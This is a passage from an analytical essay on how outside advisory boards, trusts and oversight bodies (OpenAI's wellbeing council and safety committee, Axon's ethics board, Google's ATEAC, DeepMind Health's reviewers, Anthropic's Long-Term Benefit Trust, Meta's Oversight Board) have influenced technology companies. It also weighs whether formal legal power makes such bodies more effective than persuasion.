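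Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that he had not warned his staff. The council had first met only the week before, so it can hardly have had time to study the plan.

When OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026 on its plan to allow AI-generated erotica, they unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent in unhealthy ways, and that minors would get past the age check. One member, thinking of users who had grown intensely attached to ChatGPT and later died by suicide, feared that the product would become a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

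OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" in early March, saying it wanted to work on other products first. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The company set no new release date but did not abandon the idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that people inside the company had discussed scrapping the feature altogether.

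By then the council was one of many opponents. The age check had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users would be exposed to erotic chats. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Employees doubted that the project suited OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

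The council probably did not decide the matter. An age check that failed with one minor in eight would have given OpenAI a reason to wait even if every adviser had approved. In the same week, the company closed Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, so OpenAI was already cutting back on consumer products. OpenAI also made no publicly visible change of plan for about two months after the council's unanimous objection.

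But the reason OpenAI gave in March, uncertainty about emotional attachment, closely resembled the council's first objection. The council may have persuaded someone, or OpenAI may have found the council's worry a more respectable explanation than its investors' doubts about the money. Either way, the leak strengthened the council's position, because once newspapers had printed the remark about a suicide coach, OpenAI could no longer launch the feature and cite the council as evidence that it had been careful.

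The council has also had quieter effects. OpenAI consulted members on which parental controls to build first and on how to word alerts to parents whose child may be in distress. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working with the council and a network of physicians as it prepared to let adult users name a trusted contact. OpenAI already wanted to build these features, and the council helped it do so with more tact. By June 2026 the company's page listed six members instead of eight, without explaining the change.

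### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board had twelve members, whom The Markup (2023) describes as academics, attorneys, activists and former law enforcement officials. They saw products that Axon was still considering, and they could publish their conclusions. The members' main public statement about their work does not mention pay.

The best-known success of Axon's AI ethics board came in 2019, when its first report concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed, and the company kept the technology out of its products. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes him as saying that it raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technological limitations. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*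 (2022), nine members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support laws on licence-plate readers.

Axon probably gave up little by following the 2019 advice, since a camera that identified the wrong people would have been a liability for the company as well as for the people it misidentified. The board's next big question was harder because Smith wanted the product, a Taser called Project ION that police could attach to a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year on it and considered a narrow pilot, in which officers would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The members also worked out safeguards in case Axon went ahead: Axon should never release an autonomous weapon, officers should first try to calm the situation, and a police force should need its legislature's permission.

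In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even the pilot. Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary of the majority's report, gives their reasons. Police had misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people already in restraints. Research was inconclusive on whether Tasers reduced the use of force. The majority also expected police to use the drones disproportionately against Black people and other minorities, and doubted that every force would punish officers who broke the rules.

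On 2 June, a week after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones linked to surveillance cameras for schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use and had pleaded with the company to hold back. Smith told the Associated Press that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. On 6 June nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time it had broken its commitment to consult them. Smith replied that Axon was "pausing work on this project", according to Futurism.

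Axon announced a much broader version of the project despite more than a year of work by its ethics board and a clear vote, but four days of public criticism made it stop. The resignations were only part of that pressure. EFF (2022), the digital rights group where one of the nine members who resigned worked, thanked the many people who had protested on social media. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the pause and the resignations together, so nobody can exactly separate the effect of the resignations from that of the other criticism. But only the members could tell the public that the experts Axon had chosen to judge the idea had already rejected a far more modest version.

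Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. The Markup reported that the company later bought a military drone maker. Roebuck (2026) reported in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* that Axon's deal to sell Skydio's drones to American and Canadian police was worth $1.2 billion.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a limited trial using Axon's body cameras in the Canadian city. The trial used a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), a copy of an Associated Press story. The software did not alert the officer wearing the camera during the trial. In the Daily Herald's version of the story, Smith described the work as "early-stage field research",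 not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who once chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

Axon has a reasonable defence, since face recognition has improved since 2019, which weakens the objection that it is unreliable, and a trial without live alerts is more cautious than a launch. But in 2019 Friedman and his colleagues could examine Axon's plans from inside and publish conclusions that the company had to answer, whereas by 2025 he was commenting on a trial that had already begun.

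### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to help apply the AI principles Google had adopted the year before, after employees forced it to retreat from a military contract. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented the council as a complement to Google's internal governance. Google (2019) described the council's purpose as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work", a role that gave it no power to make decisions.

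ATEAC's members had some reason to think that Google would listen. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of the members, explains in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that they were to spend the whole first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. That meeting was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. Google told them it had chosen people who would say exactly what they thought but would also change their minds when they learned something new.

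The council never met. One invited member declined within days. Employees objected to another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on gay and transgender people. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed a petition for her removal. On 4 April Google dissolved the whole council, saying in a statement quoted by Time that it "can't function as we wanted". Bryson complained that the company had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", according to Business Insider.

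The petitioners had asked Google to remove one adviser, and the company dropped the whole council. Google's employees had influence that advisers lack, because the company depends on their work every day and could do without a council that would have met about four times a year. They had changed the company's plans twice in about a year, without being appointed as advisers or having access to its senior managers.

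In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, experts suggested what Google should do next. Irina Raicu, who ran an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, criticised the company for not explaining how it had picked the council's members. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, wanted more trained ethicists. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought such a council needed the power to veto projects. That power would have made the choice of members even more contentious, because employees who objected to James as an adviser would have objected more strongly to giving her a veto.

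Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Bryson had expected a day of criticism of the company's face-recognition policy, but it never took place. The council's quick collapse also deprived Google of some of the legitimacy it had presumably hoped to gain, since many people heard about the council only because Google had abandoned it.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

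Four months before Google announced that council, DeepMind announced that it would transfer DeepMind Health, whose outside reviewers had unusual freedom, to Google. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind set up the health business in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. In April 2016, a *New Scientist* article about this arrangement led to wide criticism.

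Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, picked nine reviewers, none of whom had worked with him before. He wanted critical people who would "yell at us". The former MP Julian Huppert became chair. According to the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the members were unpaid, signed no secrecy agreements, and could speak to the press whenever they wished. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire staff and outside experts of their choice, and covered the difference when they spent £59,315 in the first year. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

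The reviewers used DeepMind's money to hire a security firm to examine the app and the data centre, and published its findings in full. The firm found eleven weaknesses, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. A legal opinion the reviewers commissioned on the patient records concluded that DeepMind had handled the data on the hospital's behalf and had not breached confidence. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the hospital, rather than DeepMind, had broken the law, which eases the concern that lawyers paid by DeepMind might have been too lenient.

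DeepMind acted on much of the first report. It dealt with the security weaknesses, published new hospital contracts and put more effort into consulting patients, where the reviewers saw a "radical transformation" by 2018. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the company for setting up a panel with its own budget and no secrecy rules, and urged others to do the same. DeepMind gained legitimacy from this, much of it deserved.

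In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked the company to explain how it meant to make money and exactly how it would work with the rest of Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google. The panel also asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if new managers dropped it. It recommended finding ways to make public commitments reliable even after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. In the company's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

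Five months later, in November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patients' data, and said that Google's scale and a new head of health would help the app reach more people. They did not mention the review panel, which Research Professional News reported would close. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plan to set up a similar panel or to publish its hospital contracts as DeepMind had done.

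The reviewers had identified the risk correctly but could not prevent it. DeepMind Health could fix its software or publish its contracts on its own, but it could not protect its promises against Alphabet unless Alphabet accepted limits on what it could do with a business it owned.

Huppert's retrospective, *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, describes an unexpected drawback of the panel's freedom. Because the members had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind could not tell them about some Alphabet-level matters. The earlier calculation of when silence is informative treated access and outspokenness as separate, but here the reviewers' freedom to speak made them less likely to hear about group-wide plans, perhaps including the move that ended their panel.

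The reviewers' terms had also begun to resemble those of ordinary advisers. By 2018 they had proposed an annual fee of £6,157 each, because unpaid work was hard for members whose employers would not donate their time. They agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. A DeepMind executive would have the final say on new reviewers. Each change was sensible, but together they would have given the company more influence over who reviewed it and when it learned of their criticism.

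Huppert judged the experiment a "mixed bag". The panel had improved how DeepMind Health worked, and some improvements carried over to its successors, although neither set up an equivalent panel. But he thought the panel had failed to show the public that the company deserved trust. Journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they took each published criticism as a hint of something worse. A company with frank reviewers may therefore look worse in the press than one whose reviewers find nothing, at least until the public gets used to frank reports.

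Google eventually decided to close the app, Streams. Imperial College Healthcare, another London hospital trust, had transferred its agreement from DeepMind to Google. It stopped using Streams in July 2021 after learning of the planned closure, according to its *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. By then nearly all the trusts had reportedly stopped using the app, although Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that the Royal Free would continue for the time being.

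### When companies gave way

In these cases, companies followed private advice when they had to give up little. Axon could do without unreliable face recognition, DeepMind could repair its software, and OpenAI could reword an alert to parents. When the advice conflicted with something a company wanted, the company went ahead, or at least kept to its plan. OpenAI told its council that it would proceed despite its concerns, and Axon announced a larger project than the one its board had voted down.

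Axon and Google changed course within days of public protests. An adviser's reputation counts against a company only when the objection becomes public, through a resignation or a leak. The effect of publicity is less clear at OpenAI, which shelved the feature after its council's objection leaked but might have done so for commercial and technical reasons alone.

Advisers who resign also lose their leverage. The nine advisers who resigned from Axon gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning. The company then had fewer critics who could see its plans early, and none of the nine could threaten to resign over face recognition in 2025.

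The advisers' gains were also easy to reverse, because they were usually company policies. Axon's managers could revisit their refusal to use face recognition, and DeepMind's practice of publishing contracts ended with its move into Google. The advisers' departure may not have caused these reversals. More than three years passed between the resignations and the Edmonton trial, and the technology changed in the meantime.

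Promises to someone outside the company lasted better. DeepMind's contracts with hospitals restricted how it could use patients' data and did not depend on the reviewers. Imperial's contract passed to Google even though the review panel did not. The Axon ethics board members who pushed the company to support laws on licence-plate readers also wanted something lasting. A law binds Axon's competitors too and remains in force after an ethics board has gone. Advisers who want a concession to last should therefore ask the company to write it into a contract with customers or to support a law.

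### Which cases become public

These four cases are a poor sample of what advisers achieve, because outsiders mostly hear about conflicts. An adviser who quietly persuades a company to drop an idea has no reason to resign, and the company has little reason to announce the change. Managers may also discard proposals because they expect advisers to object. An effective council could therefore influence a company for years without any public record of it.

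The distortion could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that advisers object to 100 plans and companies give way on 40. The public hears about 5% of the concessions and, through resignations and leaks, about 30% of the refusals. It would know of 2 concessions and 18 refusals, and would conclude that companies follow such advice 10% of the time when the true figure is 40%.

If *q* is the true share of objections that succeed, *u* is the chance that a success becomes public, and *v* is the chance that a failure does, then the share of successes among public cases is *qu* / (*qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*). This equals *q* only when *u* and *v* are the same. Without some idea of how *u* and *v* compare, nobody can work out from press reports how often advisers succeed.

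The bias can also run the other way, making advisers look more successful than they are. Companies like to announce their advisers' contributions, as OpenAI did with its council's help on parental controls. If the company in the example advertised half of its 40 concessions, the public would know of 20 concessions and 18 refusals, and would put the success rate at about 53%. Many advisers never talk about advice that a company ignored, so failures may also stay hidden. Without the leak, the public would have known OpenAI's council only as the helpful partner in the company's announcements.

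The record of DeepMind's reviewers is less distorted than the others because they had to report every year, whether or not they had disagreed with the company. They listed commendations as well as concerns, and in 2018 they reviewed how DeepMind had responded to their 2017 concerns. Their two reports cover one small business at one company, so they cannot show how often advisers in general succeed. But they include successes that would never have made the news, such as a patched security flaw, a published contract and a better patient consultation. They also include a recommendation about Alphabet that DeepMind could not carry out.

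## Do seats with formal power bind a company more?

DeepMind's reviewers wanted promises that would survive a change of managers or owners, which nobody at DeepMind could give them. Anthropic has tried to build such a promise into its share structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of outsiders, has a legal right to elect most of the company's directors, so its members need not depend on persuasion or the threat of public resignation, as Axon's ethics board had to. The trust has never openly fought the company, which makes its strength hard to judge. But two other bodies have used formal power against a technology company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and Meta's Oversight Board has been overruling Meta on individual Facebook and Instagram posts since 2021.

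### How Anthropic's trust works

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove and sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. As Anthropic explained when it introduced the trust in 2023, this lets directors consider the public but gives them no particular reason to, since their jobs would still depend on investors. Under the trust, most directors' jobs depend instead on people with no money in the company.

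The trust holds the only share of Class T, a special class of stock that pays nothing and carries no vote on the matters that stockholders generally decide. The share lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold a majority of the board's seats. The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms. Anthropic added in 2026 that they do this "in consultation with the company". Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time.

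The trustees have only indirect power over the company's products. If they think a new model is too dangerous to release, they cannot forbid it, because under the company's share prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the chief executive against the release, then ask the directors they elected to stop it. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them with directors who will stop it. A determined trust could replace the whole management this way, but it might need weeks to stop a release that a regulator could stop with a letter. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concern themselves with extreme events.

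They would also need to hear about the danger in time. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the company must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

The post also lists the members of the seven-seat board shortly before the share offering. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis. The fourth had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned.

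When the trust appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority. That majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left on 22 May. In early October the trust still had not replaced him, which left three directors on each side. Under the company's charter, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for more than four months the trust's directors could have lost any ordinary contested vote to the two Amodeis and an investor. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by electing a replacement.

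Outsiders had trouble working out which directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who tried to reconstruct the board in an online discussion, came to think that the company was probably counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee. The LessWrong post classified Liddell as a trust appointee by process of elimination.

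### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added a second special share, Class F, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and in the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Public stockholders hold the other 49.9%, so Class F can outvote them even if they all vote the same way. If most of the founders cannot agree, Class F's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date.

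A third special class, Class E, goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, read the whole prospectus and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as Class F lasts, and the trust to run it once enough founders have left.

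In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions, meant mainly to protect investors, that let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust's power grew. On Mowshowitz's reading, the people who can now overrule the trustees are insiders who run the company and own much of it, so for now the trust would face them in a serious dispute rather than the investors Anthropic first planned for.

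An earlier version of the charter gave the trust some protection. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, at least 75% of the directors had to agree to any change to its provisions on the trust. On a full board of seven, that meant six votes, including at least three of the trust's four directors. But other stockholders may be able to override the trust without changing the charter. The LessWrong post found nothing in the 2026 charter that would let them do so, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined and that might bind it to elect certain people. Four days before the prospectus appeared, a *Wall Street Journal* article, carried in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called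 the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed.

The trust has also weakened an ordinary safeguard. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors nominate new ones, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder elects most of the board, as the trust does at Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

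### The trustees as endorsers

Two of the first five trustees specialized in AI risk. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. The other three led charities. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

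By October 2026 only one of the five remained, the chairman Neil Buddy Shah, a global-health executive. His fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine (a think-tank head who also sat on Anthropic's national security council), the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kingston similarly worried that the trustees could speak to foreign policy and economics but hardly to the danger of losing control of an AI system.

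Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, is the most famous of the trustees. He chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel prize in 2022 for his research on banks. His name impresses the investors and officials a company deals with before going public, whereas Christiano's impresses people who study AI risk. Anthropic had confidentially filed listing papers with the regulator on 1 June. In the announcement of his appointment, Bernanke praised Anthropic's "unique governance structure", so he endorses the trust as well as serving on it.

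His appointment is more than symbolic, though. Kingston notes that he had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so he took the most extreme risk seriously before he joined. A former central banker also knows how an institution keeps its independence from people who want quick results. But Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen-year terms, which makes it hard for a president to replace them, while Anthropic's trustees must seek re-election every year from fellow trustees, who consult the company.

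Stubbs helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he advises the American government on defence and technology. According to Kahn, Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That is a good quality in a trustee, but outsiders cannot see whether he applies it in the role, because the trust, unlike DeepMind's reviewers, publishes no minutes or reports.

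A different difficulty is that trustees can leave to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But trustees hold no shares so that the company's success won't enrich them, and that rule gives little protection if a trustee can move within months to a senior job under the managers whom the trust's directors oversee. Any trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Britain made Rishi Sunak wait two years before he could lobby his old colleagues. A similar waiting period for trustees would be a small burden for Anthropic.

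His departure also left only three of the trust's five seats filled until Stubbs arrived. If the trust decides by simple majority, two trustees could then have chosen most of the board of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion.

### What critics and defenders say

The main criticism is that the trust may be unable to do anything that Anthropic's stockholders dislike. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made this case in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in 2024. He pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details that would show how easily they could do so. When he later got hold of the charter, he was slightly reassured to find nothing worse in it, but he kept his objections.

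*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a "modest experiment". It is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, in which the trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Someone must still be able to sue the trustees if they neglect that purpose, and the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The purpose is to benefit humanity, but no member of the public can sue to enforce it, and the company and stockholders who can sue would profit if the trustees did nothing.

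Others think the trustees need a check of that kind. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter studied the three companies they know of that gave guardians of a mission power over investors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main warning, the case of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by American state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. The next year it overrode the directors and gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

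Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large majority of investors could end the trust. He expects trustees who know this to push the company somewhat in their direction and back off before they provoke a revolt. He and Stein-Perlman agree about what the provision does, but disagree about whether trustees are worth having if they can never go further than the owners will tolerate. Fried's answer makes sense for a dispute over a licence. It is much less comforting for the extreme events that Anthropic gave as its reason for creating the trust, because trustees would then have to ask for something the owners badly did not want. The founders' new votes also weaken his argument, which relied on outside investors to keep the trustees sensible.

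Nobody has publicly identified a decision that Anthropic changed because of the trust. The trust's only visible acts are its appointments, and it chose experienced executives whom a company preparing to sell shares might have picked anyway. As with any adviser, outsiders would not see any private influence it had. The trust exists to protect decisions like Anthropic's refusal to drop its military restrictions in February 2026, but the founders wanted those restrictions themselves. How much power the trust has will become clear only when the trustees and the founders disagree. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

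### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and had no obligation to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No court or stockholder could overturn the decision.

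Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many of the staff admired Altman. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed alongside new members such as Larry Summers.

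When the directors dismissed Altman, they did not say publicly what he had misled them about, so employees and journalists had only his side. By contrast, the members who resigned from Axon's ethics board published their reasons and won a pause. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave examples only in 2024, when she said, among other things, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Formal power had not given the directors the access one would expect.

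Fried criticizes the directors for achieving the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and leading safety researchers followed. He does not say that they were wrong about Altman. In *The Economist* in 2024, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departed director, wrote that they had come to doubt that companies could govern themselves reliably under the pressure of profit, and they called for regulation.

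OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower role. It began in 2024 with Altman as a member, and some months later OpenAI made it independent of him, with Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, as chairman. The committee reviews the company's safety practices and can require changes before a model is released or halt the release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made these powers part of their terms. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints every director of the business. On safety questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' gains.

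Kolter sat on the nonprofit's board and could attend the business's board meetings without being a member. Almost everyone else on the nonprofit's board was also a director of the business, so most of the people who controlled the company for the nonprofit also helped to run it. Fried worries instead that the new directors are no more restrained from harming investors than the 2023 directors were. He concedes that they will probably do nothing drastic in the near term, but says their successors may be less friendly to investors. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if they made its shares hard to sell.

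Still, a public official outside the company can go to court over the terms, which is not the case for Anthropic's trust. The committee can also ask for a delay of a few weeks, which few employees would resign over. Whether it has done so is unknown. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say if the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

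### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It named the first members in May 2020. They included Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark; Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni journalist with a Nobel peace prize; and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*. Meta paid $130 million into a separate trust, which pays the members and staff, and added $150 million in 2022. The company therefore cannot directly stop the salaries of members whose decisions it dislikes, although the trust will eventually need more money.

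The Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. On general policy, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days. In 2023, the Board reviewed Meta's decision to leave up a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

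In 2021 users submitted more than a million appeals, and the Board decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. A body of this size cannot correct a platform's mistakes one at a time, so its influence has to come from its recommendations. By the Board's own count in late 2025, Meta had carried out or begun to carry out about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. For example, Meta began telling users which rule they had broken, and in 2024 it ended its blanket ban on using the Arabic word *shaheed*, usually translated "martyr", about people it considered dangerous. It also accepted, fully or partly, 26 of the 32 changes that the Board proposed to a programme that shielded celebrities and politicians from ordinary enforcement.

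The count gives a clearer notice the same weight as a rewritten major rule, and it includes unfinished work and changes that Meta may have planned anyway. But Axon's and Google's advisers had no comparable record. Meta's duty to reply probably helps, because the company must publish a reason when it refuses a recommendation. The steady supply of cases probably helps too, because it lets members raise ignored recommendations again.

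On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender, and search less actively for violations. These changes were larger than any the Oversight Board had obtained, and it had no case before it that it could use to stop them. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and not saying whether the company had first studied their effect on human rights, and recommended that Meta assess that effect. That month it also ordered Meta to remove three posts from the previous summer's riots in Britain.

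The binding rulings of Meta's Oversight Board are limited by the rules its members apply, most of which Meta writes. Members may also invoke international human rights standards, but if Meta dislikes a line of rulings, it can change the policy behind them. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so nobody inside the company could stop him from making such a change.

### Where legal power holds

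| Body | What it can decide | What it cannot decide | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Who fills most board seats | Releases, products, strategy | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Who runs the company | Whether the staff stay | Staff, with Microsoft's help |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Whether a release must wait | Who runs the company | OpenAI, if the attorneys general relax their terms |
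| Meta's Oversight Board | What happens in a single case | General rules | Meta, by rewriting the rules |

Legal power changes who has to act after an objection. A company can carry on when an adviser objects, leaving the adviser to find a journalist or resign, but a veto stops the company unless its managers get the veto undone, perhaps in public. A person with formal power can therefore win quietly, which hardly any of the advisers did on a matter the company cared about.

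But most decisions can be undone by somebody, and a decision stands as long as those people would lose less by living with it than by undoing it. Meta obeys its Oversight Board on single posts because restoring a post is easy, while defying a board that it set up itself would be embarrassing. In 2023, OpenAI's staff stood to lose a leader, and perhaps a great deal of money, if they accepted the board's removal of Sam Altman. To oppose it they only had to sign a letter, and they could go to Microsoft if that failed. If the safety committee ordered a short delay, OpenAI would lose some weeks of sales by complying but would break an undertaking to two attorneys general by refusing, so the order should hold. An order to stop indefinitely would be much less certain to hold, because OpenAI would lose far more by complying.

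The same comparison looks difficult for Anthropic's trustees. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At the company's market value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, each stake is worth about $25 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, which leaves each of them about $5 billion. A long pause that halved the share price would therefore cost each founder about $2.5 billion, and the charities they give to four times as much. The founders may accept that loss, since they have warned about these dangers for longer than most of the trustees. If they did not, their allies against the trust would be the employees, many of whom also hold shares.

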